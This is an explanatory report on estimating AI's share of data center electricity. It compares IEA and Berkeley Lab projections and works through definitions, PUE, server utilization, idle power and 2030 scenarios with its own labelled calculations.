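# AI's share of data center electricity

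## What counts as AI's share

Data centers house the computers that companies, governments and households use to store data and run software. A growing part of their electricity goes to artificial intelligence (AI). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030.

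No one meters AI's electricity use in data centers separately. Few governments require data centers to report their electricity use, and an operator that rents out space often cannot see what its customers' machines are running. Published shares are therefore modeled estimates, ranging from under a fifth to more than half. Some of that spread reflects real differences between years and regions, but some comes from the choice of what to count as AI and what total to divide by. Depending on that choice, a single projection for the United States in 2030 gives 55%, 62%, 75% or 84% for the same machines doing the same work.

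### Inside a data center

A data center's IT equipment consists of servers, which do the computing, storage systems, which hold data in bulk, and networking devices, which move data between machines. The building's other systems (cooling, power distribution, backup batteries and generators, and lighting) keep this equipment running. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, storage around 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% at an efficient site to more than 30% at an inefficient one.

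Engineers measure a data center's overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, a site uses half a kilowatt-hour on cooling and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses. The IEA gives a PUE of about 2 for enterprise data centers, which businesses run for their own use, and just under 1.15 for hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of companies such as Google and Microsoft.

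Every server contains ordinary processors (CPUs). An accelerated server also has specialized chips that perform many calculations in parallel, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) but sometimes custom AI chips such as Google's. AI relies on these parallel calculations both in training, which builds a model from data, and in inference, which runs the finished model for users. A server with eight accelerators can have a rated power, the maximum its maker specifies, of more than 10 kilowatts. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), puts the maximum draw of a typical two-processor server at 600 watts in 2023. The number of servers is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity they use. The IEA expects accelerated servers to stay below 10% of the world's servers through 2030 but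 to account for almost half of the growth in data center electricity use from 2024 to 2030.

### Energy is not capacity

A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy used over a period. A gigawatt (GW) measures power at a moment, or the capacity to draw it. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year comes to 8.76 TWh, but data centers do not draw their full capacity all year. Operators fill new buildings gradually, keep spare equipment for emergencies, and size electrical systems for a peak that may never occur. Servers also rarely reach their rated power. Shehabi and colleagues analyzed measurements of eight-GPU machines on demanding training runs and estimated an average draw of 7.9 kilowatts, about 78% of the rating.

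The industry nevertheless tends to talk in gigawatts of "nameplate" capacity, the computing load a building can support. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a set of slides on the same Berkeley Lab study, warned that this number may not correspond to the site's peak load or to any other figure from which its consumption could be calculated. Converting between gigawatts of capacity and terawatt-hours of consumption requires an assumption about how much of the capacity is used on average. Berkeley Lab's 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects that U.S. data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. It assumes that data centers use half of their grid connection capacity on average, which gives 148 GW of connection capacity.

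AI's share of a site's server capacity can differ from its share of the electricity those servers use. Suppose AI servers and conventional servers (ordinary processors only, not configured for AI) each make up half of the capacity. AI's share of the electricity then depends on how much power each type draws on average. In Berkeley Lab's model, an AI server draws 70% of its rated power when working and 20% when idle. Training servers have a utilization, or average computing load over the year, of 80%, so they average 60% of rated power. Inference servers are often idle between user requests, so their utilization in 2030 is only 20% and they average 30% of rated power. The same model implies that a conventional server averages about 44% of its maximum draw in an enterprise data center and 65% in a hyperscale one.

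If AI training servers and conventional enterprise servers each make up half the capacity, AI uses 58% of the server energy. If the capacity is instead split equally between AI inference servers and conventional hyperscale servers, AI uses 32%. AI's share of capacity can therefore overstate or understate its share of energy. These averages and shares are this report's calculations from the model's parameters, not figures published by Berkeley Lab. They are rough because the model starts from rated power for AI servers but from observed maximum power for conventional ones.

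The lab's High Inference Energy scenario shows the effect at national scale. Smith and colleagues raise the utilization of inference servers to 30% and their idle power to 30% of rated power. The number of machines doesn't change, and the grid connection capacity needed stays at 148 GW, but electricity use rises from 649 to 782 TWh and AI servers' share of it rises from 55% to 59%.

### Four things that go by the name of AI

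Most readers think of AI's share as the electricity used by AI workloads, meaning all training and inference on any hardware. No one can observe this quantity. The IEA notes that comprehensive data on workloads do not exist, that AI is getting harder to separate from other software as it spreads into ordinary services, and that some definitions leave out older kinds of AI.

Analysts therefore often count accelerated servers instead. Market research firms track shipments of the chips, and analysts combine these figures with estimates of the servers' power use to estimate energy use. The IEA calls the result an "imperfect proxy" because it misses some inference that runs on conventional servers and includes some non-AI work that runs on accelerated ones. The first error makes the estimate too low and the second makes it too high, and it is hard to tell which is larger without workload data.

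Berkeley Lab counts AI servers, a slightly wider group than accelerated servers. It also includes machines with two ordinary processors and no accelerators that manufacturers configure for AI, with more memory, stronger networking and higher-power processors than a conventional server. Smith and colleagues assign all of these processor-only machines to inference, reasoning that most training needs accelerators.

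The widest unit is the whole AI-focused data center, a facility designed mainly for AI computing. The IEA calls the most advanced of these "AI factories". *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a slide presentation for the agency, divides all data center electricity between "AI-optimised" and "conventional" facilities. Figures for whole facilities include the cooling, storage, network and any conventional servers in those buildings, but exclude AI that runs elsewhere.

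### Three totals to divide by

AI's share can be calculated as a percentage of the electricity used by all servers, by all IT equipment, or by the whole data center, including cooling and power losses. A smaller total gives a larger share. The IEA's figures for 2024 put accelerated servers worldwide at 24% of server electricity and 15% of all data center electricity. Both percentages describe the same amount of energy, so an analyst who cites 24% and another who cites 15% may appear to disagree when they don't.

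### Hard cases

The definitions come apart once one asks where a particular machine belongs.

| Case | AI workload? | Accelerated server? | AI server in Berkeley Lab's model? | In an AI-focused data center? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation system on GPUs | Yes, unless the definition leaves out older AI | Yes | Yes | Depends on the building |
| Scientific simulation on GPUs | No | Yes | No by definition, probably yes in the count | Depends on the building |
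| Small AI model on ordinary processors | Yes | No | Only if the server is configured for AI | Depends on the building |
| AI rack in a mixed cloud facility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptocurrency mining | No | No | No | No |

Recommendation systems, which pick the next video or advertisement, are a form of machine learning, but many people who ask about AI's electricity use are thinking of chatbots. Hardware counts do not separate the two. Smith and colleagues count the chips that Google and Meta design for themselves as AI accelerators, and do not sort them by the kind of model they run. A share based on accelerators would therefore overstate generative AI's share by an unknown amount.

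Shehabi and colleagues' estimate of AI's electricity use may include some scientific simulation. They define AI accelerated servers as machines dedicated to AI workloads, but they estimate the number of these servers from shipments of data center GPUs and allocate every GPU to either training or inference. Unless the market data already exclude GPUs used for simulations such as climate modeling, the electricity those GPUs use is counted as AI's.

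Measures based on hardware can also miss AI work, such as a small model running on ordinary processors. If a company runs an AI spam filter on a conventional server, only a measure based on workloads would count it. If the company runs the same filter on a processor-only server configured for AI, Berkeley Lab counts the server's electricity, but a tally of accelerated servers leaves it out.

An AI rack in a mixed cloud facility counts toward AI's share under every definition except the one based on buildings. That definition also counts conventional servers in AI-focused facilities, which may offset the omission. Using it requires a judgment about which facilities are AI-focused rather than mixed.

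Whether to count cryptocurrency mining affects only the denominator of AI's share. Mining is not AI, but it uses a lot of electricity in buildings full of specialized computers. Berkeley Lab leaves it out of the data center total, and Shehabi and colleagues estimated it in a separate chapter. Including it would lower AI's share. For instance, adding a hypothetical 65 TWh of mining to the 2030 total would cut the share from 55% to 50%.

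### One projection, four percentages

The 649 TWh for 2030 is the Reference Case, or central projection, of Smith and colleagues. They calculate it from equipment shipments and the power draw of each type of machine. They report that AI servers account for 84% of server electricity and 55% of all data center electricity. Together with their average PUE of 1.36, these shares are enough to calculate the rest of the breakdown.

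AI servers use 55% of 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh. If that is 84% of server electricity, all servers use about 425 TWh. Dividing 649 TWh by the PUE of 1.36 gives about 477 TWh for IT equipment, which leaves about 52 TWh for storage and networking. The other 172 TWh goes to cooling and other overhead. AI servers therefore use about 75% of IT electricity.

The numerator of the published 55% counts only the electricity AI servers use, while the denominator also includes cooling for every machine in the building. The other 45% therefore includes the electricity that cools AI servers. Adding this overhead to AI's share requires a PUE for AI servers, which Smith and colleagues estimate at 1.136 for facilities that serve AI equipment in 2030. Multiplying the AI servers' 357 TWh by 1.136 gives about 405 TWh, or 62% of the total.

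| AI electricity | Divided by | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers, 357 TWh | All servers, 425 TWh | 84% | Published by Berkeley Lab |
| AI servers, 357 TWh | IT equipment, 477 TWh | 75% | Calculated here |
| AI servers with their overhead, 405 TWh | Whole data centers, 649 TWh | 62% | Calculated here |
| AI servers, 357 TWh | Whole data centers, 649 TWh | 55% | Published by Berkeley Lab |

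The 62% is only indicative. If AI servers have so little overhead, the remaining IT equipment, which uses about 120 TWh, must account for the other 123 TWh or so of overhead. That implies a PUE of about 2 for everything except AI servers, which looks high. It is the IEA's figure for enterprise data centers, and much of this equipment will be in hyperscale data centers with far lower PUEs.

The High Inference Energy case provides a check on the 62% estimate. In that case, AI servers use roughly 104 TWh more than in the Reference Case and total electricity use rises by 133 TWh, although Smith and colleagues leave the energy use of all other IT equipment unchanged. Each extra terawatt-hour used by AI servers therefore adds about 1.27 TWh to the total. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.19 to 1.37, but not as low as 1.136. Many of the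 AI servers in the model may be in less efficient buildings than the AI facilities to which the 1.136 applies. At 1.27, AI servers and their overhead would use about 70% of the 2030 total. If overhead were instead spread evenly across all IT equipment, they would use 75%. The 62% estimate is therefore more likely too low than too high.

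## Electricity used by AI servers in the United States

The U.S. government has little measured data on how much electricity data centers use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, approached 50 facilities and received nine responses. A Senate bill, the Clean Cloud Act of 2025, would let federal agencies collect data on each site's annual electricity use, but site totals would not separate the electricity used for AI from that used for other work.

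To calculate how much electricity AI servers use, Berkeley Lab researchers buy data on server and chip shipments, estimate how many of those machines are still running in a given year, and multiply that number by the power each one draws. The lab published its first such estimate in December 2024. The June 2026 update keeps the formulas but changes many of the inputs, mostly those for AI.

### From shipments to terawatt-hours

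The calculation starts with the installed base (IB), all servers switched on in year t:

IB(t) = IB(t − 1) + shipments(t) − shipments(t − L)

The model assumes that every server of a given type lasts exactly L years, so an AI server shipped in 2025 with a five-year lifetime drops out of the count in 2030. Using this method, Smith and colleagues estimate that 30.9 million servers were installed in the United States in 2024, of which 4.2 million were accelerated. For 2030, they project 29.6 million conventional servers and nearly 19 million AI servers.

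The next step is each machine's average power over the year. For a conventional server, U is utilization:

P(average) = P(idle) + U × (P(maximum) − P(idle))

At 20% utilization, the server's average draw is a fifth of the way from its idle draw to its maximum. For an AI server, the calculation starts from rated power and treats the machine as either busy or idle:

P(busy) = α × P(rated)

P(average) = T × P(busy) + (1 − T) × P(idle)

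Here α is the fraction of rated power that a busy server draws, and T is the fraction of the year it is busy, for which the researchers use its utilization. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year, adding up all types of equipment and applying the PUE gives the total:

E(IT) = sum over equipment types of IB × P(average) × 8,760

E(total) = E(IT) × PUE

In the Reference Case, AI servers use about 357 TWh in 2030. Dividing this by 19 million servers and 8,760 hours gives an average of about 2.1 kilowatts per server (calculated here). This is consistent with Smith and colleagues' averages for that period, which are just over 2 kilowatts for servers with four GPUs or with custom chips, and about 4 kilowatts for servers with eight GPUs. AI servers make up less than 40% of all servers in 2030 but use 84% of server electricity.

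### The 2024 report

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that U.S. data centers used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. They estimated that use by GPU-accelerated AI servers rose from less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023, while use by conventional servers rose from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023. On these figures, AI servers used about 23% of all data center electricity in 2023 and just over 40% of server electricity (both percentages calculated here).

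The report gives a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, and much of the spread comes from different forecasts of GPU shipments. The market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) sharply raised its forecast between 2023 and 2024. Shehabi and colleagues used the older forecast for the low end and the newer one for the high end. They also varied the power draw of busy AI servers, the time those servers spend working, and the PUE.

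All servers together use 240 to 380 TWh in the range projected for 2028. Researchers expected AI to use 165 to 326 TWh of that, according to a 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted by the forum user coyotino. That leaves about 75 TWh for conventional servers at the low end and 54 TWh at the high end. Conventional servers use less when the total is higher because the 2024 model fixed the total number of servers, so each additional AI server replaced a conventional one. If the low AI figure belongs with the low data center total and the high with the high, AI's share of data center electricity in 2028 is 51% to 56% (calculated here).

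### What the update changed

The updated total for 2024 is 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier range. Smith and colleagues also slightly lowered their estimates for previous years. They attribute the reduction mainly to lower reported GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 and to new assumptions about inference servers.

AI servers used roughly a quarter of the 192 TWh in 2024, assuming that storage and conventional servers used only a little more electricity than in 2023 (calculated here). Cooling and other overhead took 31% of the total and networking 4.5%, which leaves about 124 TWh for servers and storage. In the 2024 report, storage used 16 TWh in 2023 and conventional servers nearly 60 TWh. Allowing for slight growth in both leaves somewhat less than 50 TWh for AI servers. In 2024, the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research organization, estimated a lower share of 10%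 to 20%, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Reference Case then rises to 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and 649 TWh in 2030. The 2030 figure is far above the IEA's early 2025 projection of roughly 430 TWh for the United States. AI servers account for 55% of the 2030 total. If they used a quarter of the total in 2024, then by this report's calculation they account for about two thirds of the growth from 2024 to 2030, excluding the electricity used to cool them.

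IDC's latest forecasts for accelerator shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than its earlier ones, even though its revenue forecasts have risen substantially. Manufacturers are selling fewer, larger and more expensive chips, so a lower unit count doesn't mean lower electricity use. IDC accounts for this by converting future high-end GPUs into equivalent numbers of Nvidia B300s. This is a reasonable unit for energy estimates because the supply of silicon limits chip production and a chip's power consumption grows with its silicon area.

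Including custom AI chips raised the estimate. The 2024 report had counted only GPUs, but custom chips made up 27% of the roughly seven million accelerators shipped in 2024. IDC estimates only worldwide shipments of custom chips, and the Reference Case counts all of them as being in the United States. Some are certainly elsewhere, since Google rents out computing time on its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Counting them all probably overstates AI's electricity use, by an amount no one can yet estimate.

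Smith and colleagues also shortened the lifetime of accelerated servers from 5.7 years to five. An unnamed Google architect put the lifetime of data center GPUs at one to three years, but Google has said that its eight-year-old AI chips are still fully used. Cutting the lifetime to four years reduces the number of AI servers in 2030 from nearly 19 million to 16 million and total electricity use from 649 to 590 TWh. Shortening the lifetime by a fifth cuts AI servers' electricity use by only about an eighth (calculated here), because the oldest machines in a fast-growing fleet are the fewest and draw the least power. The scenario also leaves purchases unchanged, and the effect would be even smaller if operators replaced worn-out servers sooner.

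The update's largest reversal is in the share of AI server electricity used for training. The 2024 report projected that training would overtake inference by 2028 and use 50% to 53% of the total. The update puts training at about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and only 20% in 2030, based on figures from the market research firm Omdia. The researchers also lowered the assumed utilization of inference servers from a constant 40% to a level that reaches 20% in 2030. Several industry experts had told them that operators install enough inference servers for the busiest hours and that much of this capacity sits idle the rest of the time.

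### How much power an AI server really draws

Under these assumptions, training accounts for 20% of AI server power and runs at 80% utilization, while inference accounts for 80% and runs at 20% utilization. Average utilization in 2030 is therefore 32%. In the model, a server draws 70% of its rated power when busy and 20% when idle, so the average draw is 0.32 × 70% + 0.68 × 20%, or about 36% of rated power. The averages in this passage were calculated for this report.

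If inference utilization had stayed at 40%, the average would be 44%. Changing that one assumption would reduce AI servers' projected electricity use in 2030 by about 80 TWh, and there is almost no measured data on inference utilization.

In the High Inference Energy scenario, idle draw and inference utilization are both 30%. Average utilization is then 40%, and average draw is 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30%, or 46%. This is 28% more than in the Reference Case, which matches the increase Smith and colleagues report. Idle draw has a larger effect than utilization, since raising only idle draw gives an average draw of about 43%, while raising only utilization gives 40%.

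Inference servers spend little time working. At 20% utilization, idle draw accounts for more than half of the electricity an inference server uses. An error in the figure for idle draw therefore affects the national total more than an equally large error in the figure for draw when busy.

### The dispute over idle power

Berkeley Lab rounded the 20% figure up from a measurement by Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024). In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, they tested a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory and found that it drew about 18% of its rated 10.2 kilowatts when idle.

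Industry experts suggested to Smith and colleagues that idle servers in commercial use could draw up to 50% of their rated power, particularly in data centers running inference for users who expect quick replies. Operators can change the power management settings to keep a server in a more active state, so that it answers requests faster but draws more power while it waits. A hardware architect at a major chip maker supported the original 20% figure, but couldn't say whether it holds once customers install and manage the servers.

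The architect's account and the Brookhaven test concern what the hardware can do, so they are compatible with the experts' account of how operators may choose to use it. A national estimate depends on the operators' settings, and no one has published measurements of them.

The High Inference Energy scenario assumes that idle AI servers draw 30% of rated power, only a third of the way from the measured value to the experts' figure of 50%. If all AI servers idled at 50% and nothing else changed, their average draw would be 56% of rated power. Total data center electricity use in 2030 would be roughly 900 TWh, above the 843 TWh at the top of the update's published range, and AI servers' share would be a little over 60% (calculated here). This is an extreme case, because the experts said only that idle power could reach 50% in some data centers. Still, the published range leaves out a possibility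 that people in the industry take seriously.

### The scenarios for 2030

Smith and colleagues changed one group of assumptions at a time, then combined the lowest and the highest values of all of them.

| Scenario | Change from the Reference Case | Total, TWh | AI servers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | None | 649 | 55% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | 53% |
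| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 | 55–56% (calculated here) |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 | About 53% (calculated here) |
| High Inference Energy | Higher idle draw and inference utilization | 782 | 59% |
| All low values combined | | 521 | About 50% (calculated here) |
| All high values combined | | 843 | About 60% (calculated here) |

The share calculations assume that each additional terawatt-hour (TWh) AI servers use adds about 1.27 TWh to the total, the ratio implied by the High Inference Energy scenario.

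The highest total is 62% above the lowest, but AI servers' share varies by only about ten percentage points. This is partly because AI servers make up so much of the total that their electricity use and the total rise and fall together. It is also because the updated model no longer ties the number of conventional servers to the number of AI servers, and keeps conventional servers' electricity use the same in every scenario. Varying it would make little difference, since conventional servers use only about 68 TWh in 2030. If they used 20% more, AI's share would drop to about 53% (calculated here).

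Cooling could affect AI's share more. The lab's PUE values come from simulations that assume cooling systems run as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues say is rarely the case. They varied future PUE values by 10% in either direction, but the update holds them fixed. If the national PUE were 10% higher than the update's 1.36, AI servers would still use 357 TWh, but total data center electricity use would rise, and AI servers' share would fall from 55% to 50% (calculated here).

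### Which inputs rest on measurement

| Input | Value for 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator shipments | 19 million a year | Market data from IDC, compared with Omdia's |
| AI server rated power | Varies by model | Nvidia's specifications; Omdia's estimates for AMD, Amazon and Google designs |
| Busy draw | 70% of rated power | Measurements of training runs, reduced by judgment |
| Idle draw | 20% of rated power | Measurement of an H100 server |
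| Training utilization | 80% | Expert opinion |
| Inference utilization | 20% | Expert opinion |
| Training's part of AI server power | 20% | Omdia |
| Accelerated server lifetime | Five years | Typical lifetimes reported by IDC and Omdia |
| PUE of facilities serving AI equipment | 1.136 | Simulation, adjusted to industry figures |

The figure for the power servers draw when busy has the best support. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined the Brookhaven data with public benchmark results from a commercial operator, Sustainable Metal Cloud, whose runs used up to 64 servers at once. Even demanding training runs averaged no more than 76% of rated power. Lighter work drew much less. One run training an image classifier at Brookhaven averaged 4.6 kilowatts, or 45% of the rating. Berkeley Lab chose 70% to allow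 for a mix of workloads.

All of these measurements come from training runs on H100 servers. In the 2030 projection, 80% of AI server power goes to inference, and most of the GPUs shipped that year are newer types. The model therefore applies its best measurements to different hardware and workloads. This mismatch may matter little for the power servers draw while busy, since inference servers are busy only a fifth of the time.

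Some of the shipment data are forecasts for chips that no one has ordered yet. In *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, a set of slides on the first study, Shehabi (2025) said that forecasts three to four years ahead can be based on chip orders and facilities under construction, and called anything longer "anyone's guess". Smith and colleagues are more cautious about chips, saying that orders extend only six months to two years ahead and that uncertainty grows beyond that. Their shipment data run through the third quarter of 2025, so by that standard, their forecast that manufacturers will ship 4.4 million accelerated servers to the United States in 2030 goes well beyond what orders can confirm.

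## Accelerated servers and AI-focused data centers worldwide

Berkeley Lab's estimates cover only the United States. The IEA applies much the same shipment-based method to the whole world, but it has published two measures of AI's electricity use, one for accelerated servers and one for whole AI-focused data centers. They are easy to confuse because both grow almost fivefold from 2024 to 2030, and both come from projections in which data centers use about 945 TWh in 2030. Accelerated servers account for about a third of that total, while AI-focused data centers account for about half.

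### Accelerated servers

*Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's April 2025 report, projects in its central scenario, the Base Case, that data centers' electricity use will grow from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. In this projection, electricity use grows by 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% a year for conventional servers. Accelerated servers account for almost half of the 530 TWh increase, conventional servers for around 20%, cooling and other infrastructure for around 20%, and storage and networking for around 10%.

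AI's share in 2030 follows from these numbers. Let A be the electricity accelerated servers used in 2024. Six years of 30% growth multiply A by 4.83, so the increase is 3.83 × A. If "almost half" means 45% to 50% of 530 TWh, then:

3.83 × A = 239 to 265 TWh

A = 62 to 69 TWh

That is 15% to 17% of the 2024 total, and it grows to between 301 and 334 TWh in 2030, or 32% to 35% of that year's total (calculated here). The IEA (2025) gives 15% for 2024, which matches the low end, so "almost half" probably means about 45%. That would put the 2030 share at about 32%.

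On these figures, conventional servers would still use at least as much electricity as accelerated servers in 2030. Their use would rise from just under 200 TWh in 2024 to 300 to 330 TWh, calculated here from either the IEA's growth rate or its share of the increase. Accelerated servers would account for roughly half of the world's server electricity, whereas Berkeley Lab expects AI servers to account for 84% in the United States. Geography may explain some of the difference, but the two organizations also expect very different amounts of AI hardware.

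### AI-focused data centers

The IEA reports that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while data centers as a whole used 17% more. It expects the AI-focused ones to triple their use by 2030, as the total goes from 485 to 950 TWh. Kauf adds that conventional facilities will use 40% more. Those four numbers are enough to solve for the shares. If x is what AI-focused data centers used in 2025:

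3x + 1.4 × (485 − x) = 950

This gives 169 TWh in 2025, or 35% of the total, and 508 TWh in 2030, or 53%.

Both shares are too high for this projection, because "triple" is a rounded figure. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the full report of April 2026 that shares its title with Kauf's slides, projects that AI-focused data centers will more than triple their consumption, to around 465 TWh in 2030. That is 49% of the 945 TWh in its data tables (calculated here). Conventional facilities use the other 480 TWh. If their consumption grows by 40% from 2025 to 2030, they used about 343 TWh in 2025, which leaves 142 TWh, or 29%, for AI-focused data centers. Because the 40% is also rounded, the 2025 share could be anywhere from 27% to 32%.

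Growth of 50% in 2025 implies that AI-focused data centers used about 95 TWh in 2024, or 23% of all data center electricity that year. They would then have accounted for about two thirds of the worldwide growth in data center electricity use in 2025.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated servers | 62 TWh, 15% | | 301 TWh, 32% |
| AI-focused data centers | 95 TWh, 23% | 142 TWh, 29% | 465 TWh, 49% |

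Of the figures in the table, only the 15% and the 465 TWh come from the IEA. The rest are calculations made here.

The growth from 95 to 465 TWh also fits the agency's projection a year earlier that AI-optimized data centers would more than quadruple their demand by 2030, as reported in *IEA Report*, ERRA's notice about the April 2025 report.

AI's share roughly doubles on either measure. Comparing the 15% for 2024 with the 49% for 2030 mixes the two measures and makes the share appear to more than triple.

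### How the IEA decides what is AI-focused

The IEA describes AI-focused data centers as those with large numbers of servers carrying accelerators for training and running AI models. It sets no minimum for the number of these servers or their share of the site's power. Its glossary defines accelerated and conventional servers, and hyperscale, enterprise and colocation data centers (the last rent out space or computing to customers), but not AI-focused ones. The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* gives typical sizes of 10 to 25 megawatts for a conventional data center and 100 megawatts or more for a hyperscale AI-focused one. Size can't define an AI-focused data center, though, because a large cloud site with few accelerators could draw just as much power.

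The agency's model also has no category for AI-focused data centers. It sorts facilities into enterprise, colocation and hyperscale, and calculates each group's electricity use from the equipment inside. The AI-focused figure must come from a further step, which seems likely to rely on the number of accelerated servers.

The IEA's capacity figures allow a rough check. In the Base Case, companies add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, and annual shipments of accelerators rise 2.2-fold from 2025. If annual capacity additions grow by the same factor in equal steps, companies install about 78 GW from 2026 through 2030. That is 45% of the 174 GW of IT equipment the IEA expects in 2030, not far from the 49% of electricity it assigns to AI-focused data centers (the 78 GW and the 45% were calculated here). The IEA may therefore have based its 49% on accelerated servers and their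 supporting equipment rather than on a survey of buildings. The check is inconclusive, because a count of buildings could produce a similar number.

Cooling and other overhead explain part of the gap between the two measures. If accelerated servers use 301 TWh in 2030 and have the IEA's worldwide average PUE of 1.29, they use 388 TWh including overhead, or 41% of the total. At the PUE of 1.10 the IEA projects for hyperscale sites, they use 331 TWh, or 35% (both calculated here). The remaining 77 to 134 TWh would have to come from storage, networking and conventional servers in AI-focused buildings, or from changes the IEA made to its AI forecast between the two reports. Leaving accelerated servers in mixed buildings out of the AI-focused figure, if the IEA does so, would narrow the gap.

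### Four cases for 2030

The IEA gives three alternatives to its Base Case. In the Lift-Off Case, companies and consumers adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and grid operators clear construction bottlenecks. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI and other digital services is the same as in the Base Case but is met with smaller and more efficient models, better hardware, and more computing on users' own devices. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, AI earns less than investors hope, and local constraints delay new sites.

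| Case | 2030, TWh | 2035, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 833 | 942 |

In the IEA's 2025 projections, the Lift-Off Case had consumption tripling by 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. The 2026 projections above put it much closer to the Base Case, mainly because of physical limits on what companies can build in time. One limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Analysts estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start up. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

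The four totals for 2030 are within about 20% of each other, but AI's share could vary more than that suggests, because the mix of site types differs between cases. In the IEA's Headwinds Case, hyperscale and colocation sites together use 155 TWh less than in the Base Case, while enterprise sites use 42 TWh more. In the High Efficiency Case, enterprise sites use half as much as in the Base Case, and the other two types use slightly more.

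AI-focused data centers would use 37% of data center electricity in 2030 in the Headwinds Case, 51% in the Lift-Off Case and 57% in the High Efficiency Case (calculated here). These figures assume that no enterprise site is AI-focused, and that AI-focused data centers account for all the differences between cases at the other two types of site. The assumptions are crude and probably exaggerate the spread, since some of the change must come from ordinary cloud computing. Still, the results show that efficiency could raise AI's share if the savings come mostly from old corporate server rooms.

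### The November 2026 projection

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA raised its central projection for 2030 to about 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). The new projection is almost the same as the Lift-Off Case from seven months earlier.

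If "AI facilities" means AI-focused data centers and the increase runs from 2025, they add about 386 TWh to the 142 TWh estimated above, giving 528 TWh in 2030, or 53% of the total (calculated here). Reading "about three quarters" as 70% to 80% gives a range of 50% to 55%. The central value matches the 53% obtained from the rounded growth figures by coincidence, since the two calculations use different totals and different growth for AI-focused facilities. In the April projection, AI-focused data centers accounted for about 70% of the increase, so on these numbers AI accounts for the whole upward revision.

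### Why the U.S. totals differ

The IEA estimates that U.S. data centers used 183 TWh of electricity in 2024, close to the 192 TWh estimated by Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab. But for 2030, Berkeley Lab's projection is 52% higher than the IEA's, which has hardly changed since the 2025 report.

| United States, 2030 | IEA | Berkeley Lab |
|---|---|---|
| All data center electricity | 426 TWh | 649 TWh |
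| IT equipment | 345 TWh | 477 TWh (calculated here) |
| Average PUE | 1.23 | 1.36 |

Berkeley Lab's higher PUE accounts for between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the 223 TWh gap, and its higher figure for IT equipment accounts for the rest. The split, calculated here, depends on which of the two inputs is changed first. Berkeley Lab's figure for AI servers alone is about 357 TWh, more than the IEA's figure for all servers, storage systems and network devices in the country.

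The IEA must be assuming fewer or less powerful servers in the United States than Smith and colleagues, whose total is higher. The IEA bases its server lifetimes, idle power and utilization on Shehabi and colleagues' 2024 report. Smith and colleagues have since lowered the lifetime of accelerated servers and the utilization of inference servers, which, if anything, should have made their total lower than the IEA's.

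A comparison of shipments supports the same conclusion. Berkeley Lab puts an AI server's average draw at 2.1 kilowatts, or 36% of its rated power, which implies a rating of roughly 5.9 kilowatts. The 4.4 million accelerated servers in its U.S. shipment forecast for 2030 would then have a combined rating of about 26 GW and draw about 18 GW when busy (calculated here). The IEA projects that the entire world will add around 20 GW. Berkeley Lab's U.S. figure is about as large as the IEA's global figure, whether the 20 GW refers to rated power or actual maximum draw, even though the IEA places less than half of the world's IT capacity in the United States in 2030.

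Berkeley Lab and the IEA differ partly because they make different assumptions about where chips are installed. Berkeley Lab assigns all custom AI chips to the United States, whereas the IEA distributes equipment among regions using IDC's regional breakdown, national levels of digitalization, market revenues and databases of planned projects.

The forecasts also differ in age and purpose. The IEA's main listed source for shipments is a 2024 IDC projection that ends in 2028, which it checks against newer data from Omdia and others. Smith and colleagues had information up to November 2025 and forecasts through 2030. The IEA's Base Case also allows for shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections, whereas Smith and colleagues extend current industry trends and do not model changes in supply chains or grid power availability. If utilities can't connect new sites fast enough,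 some servers will start running later than Berkeley Lab projects.

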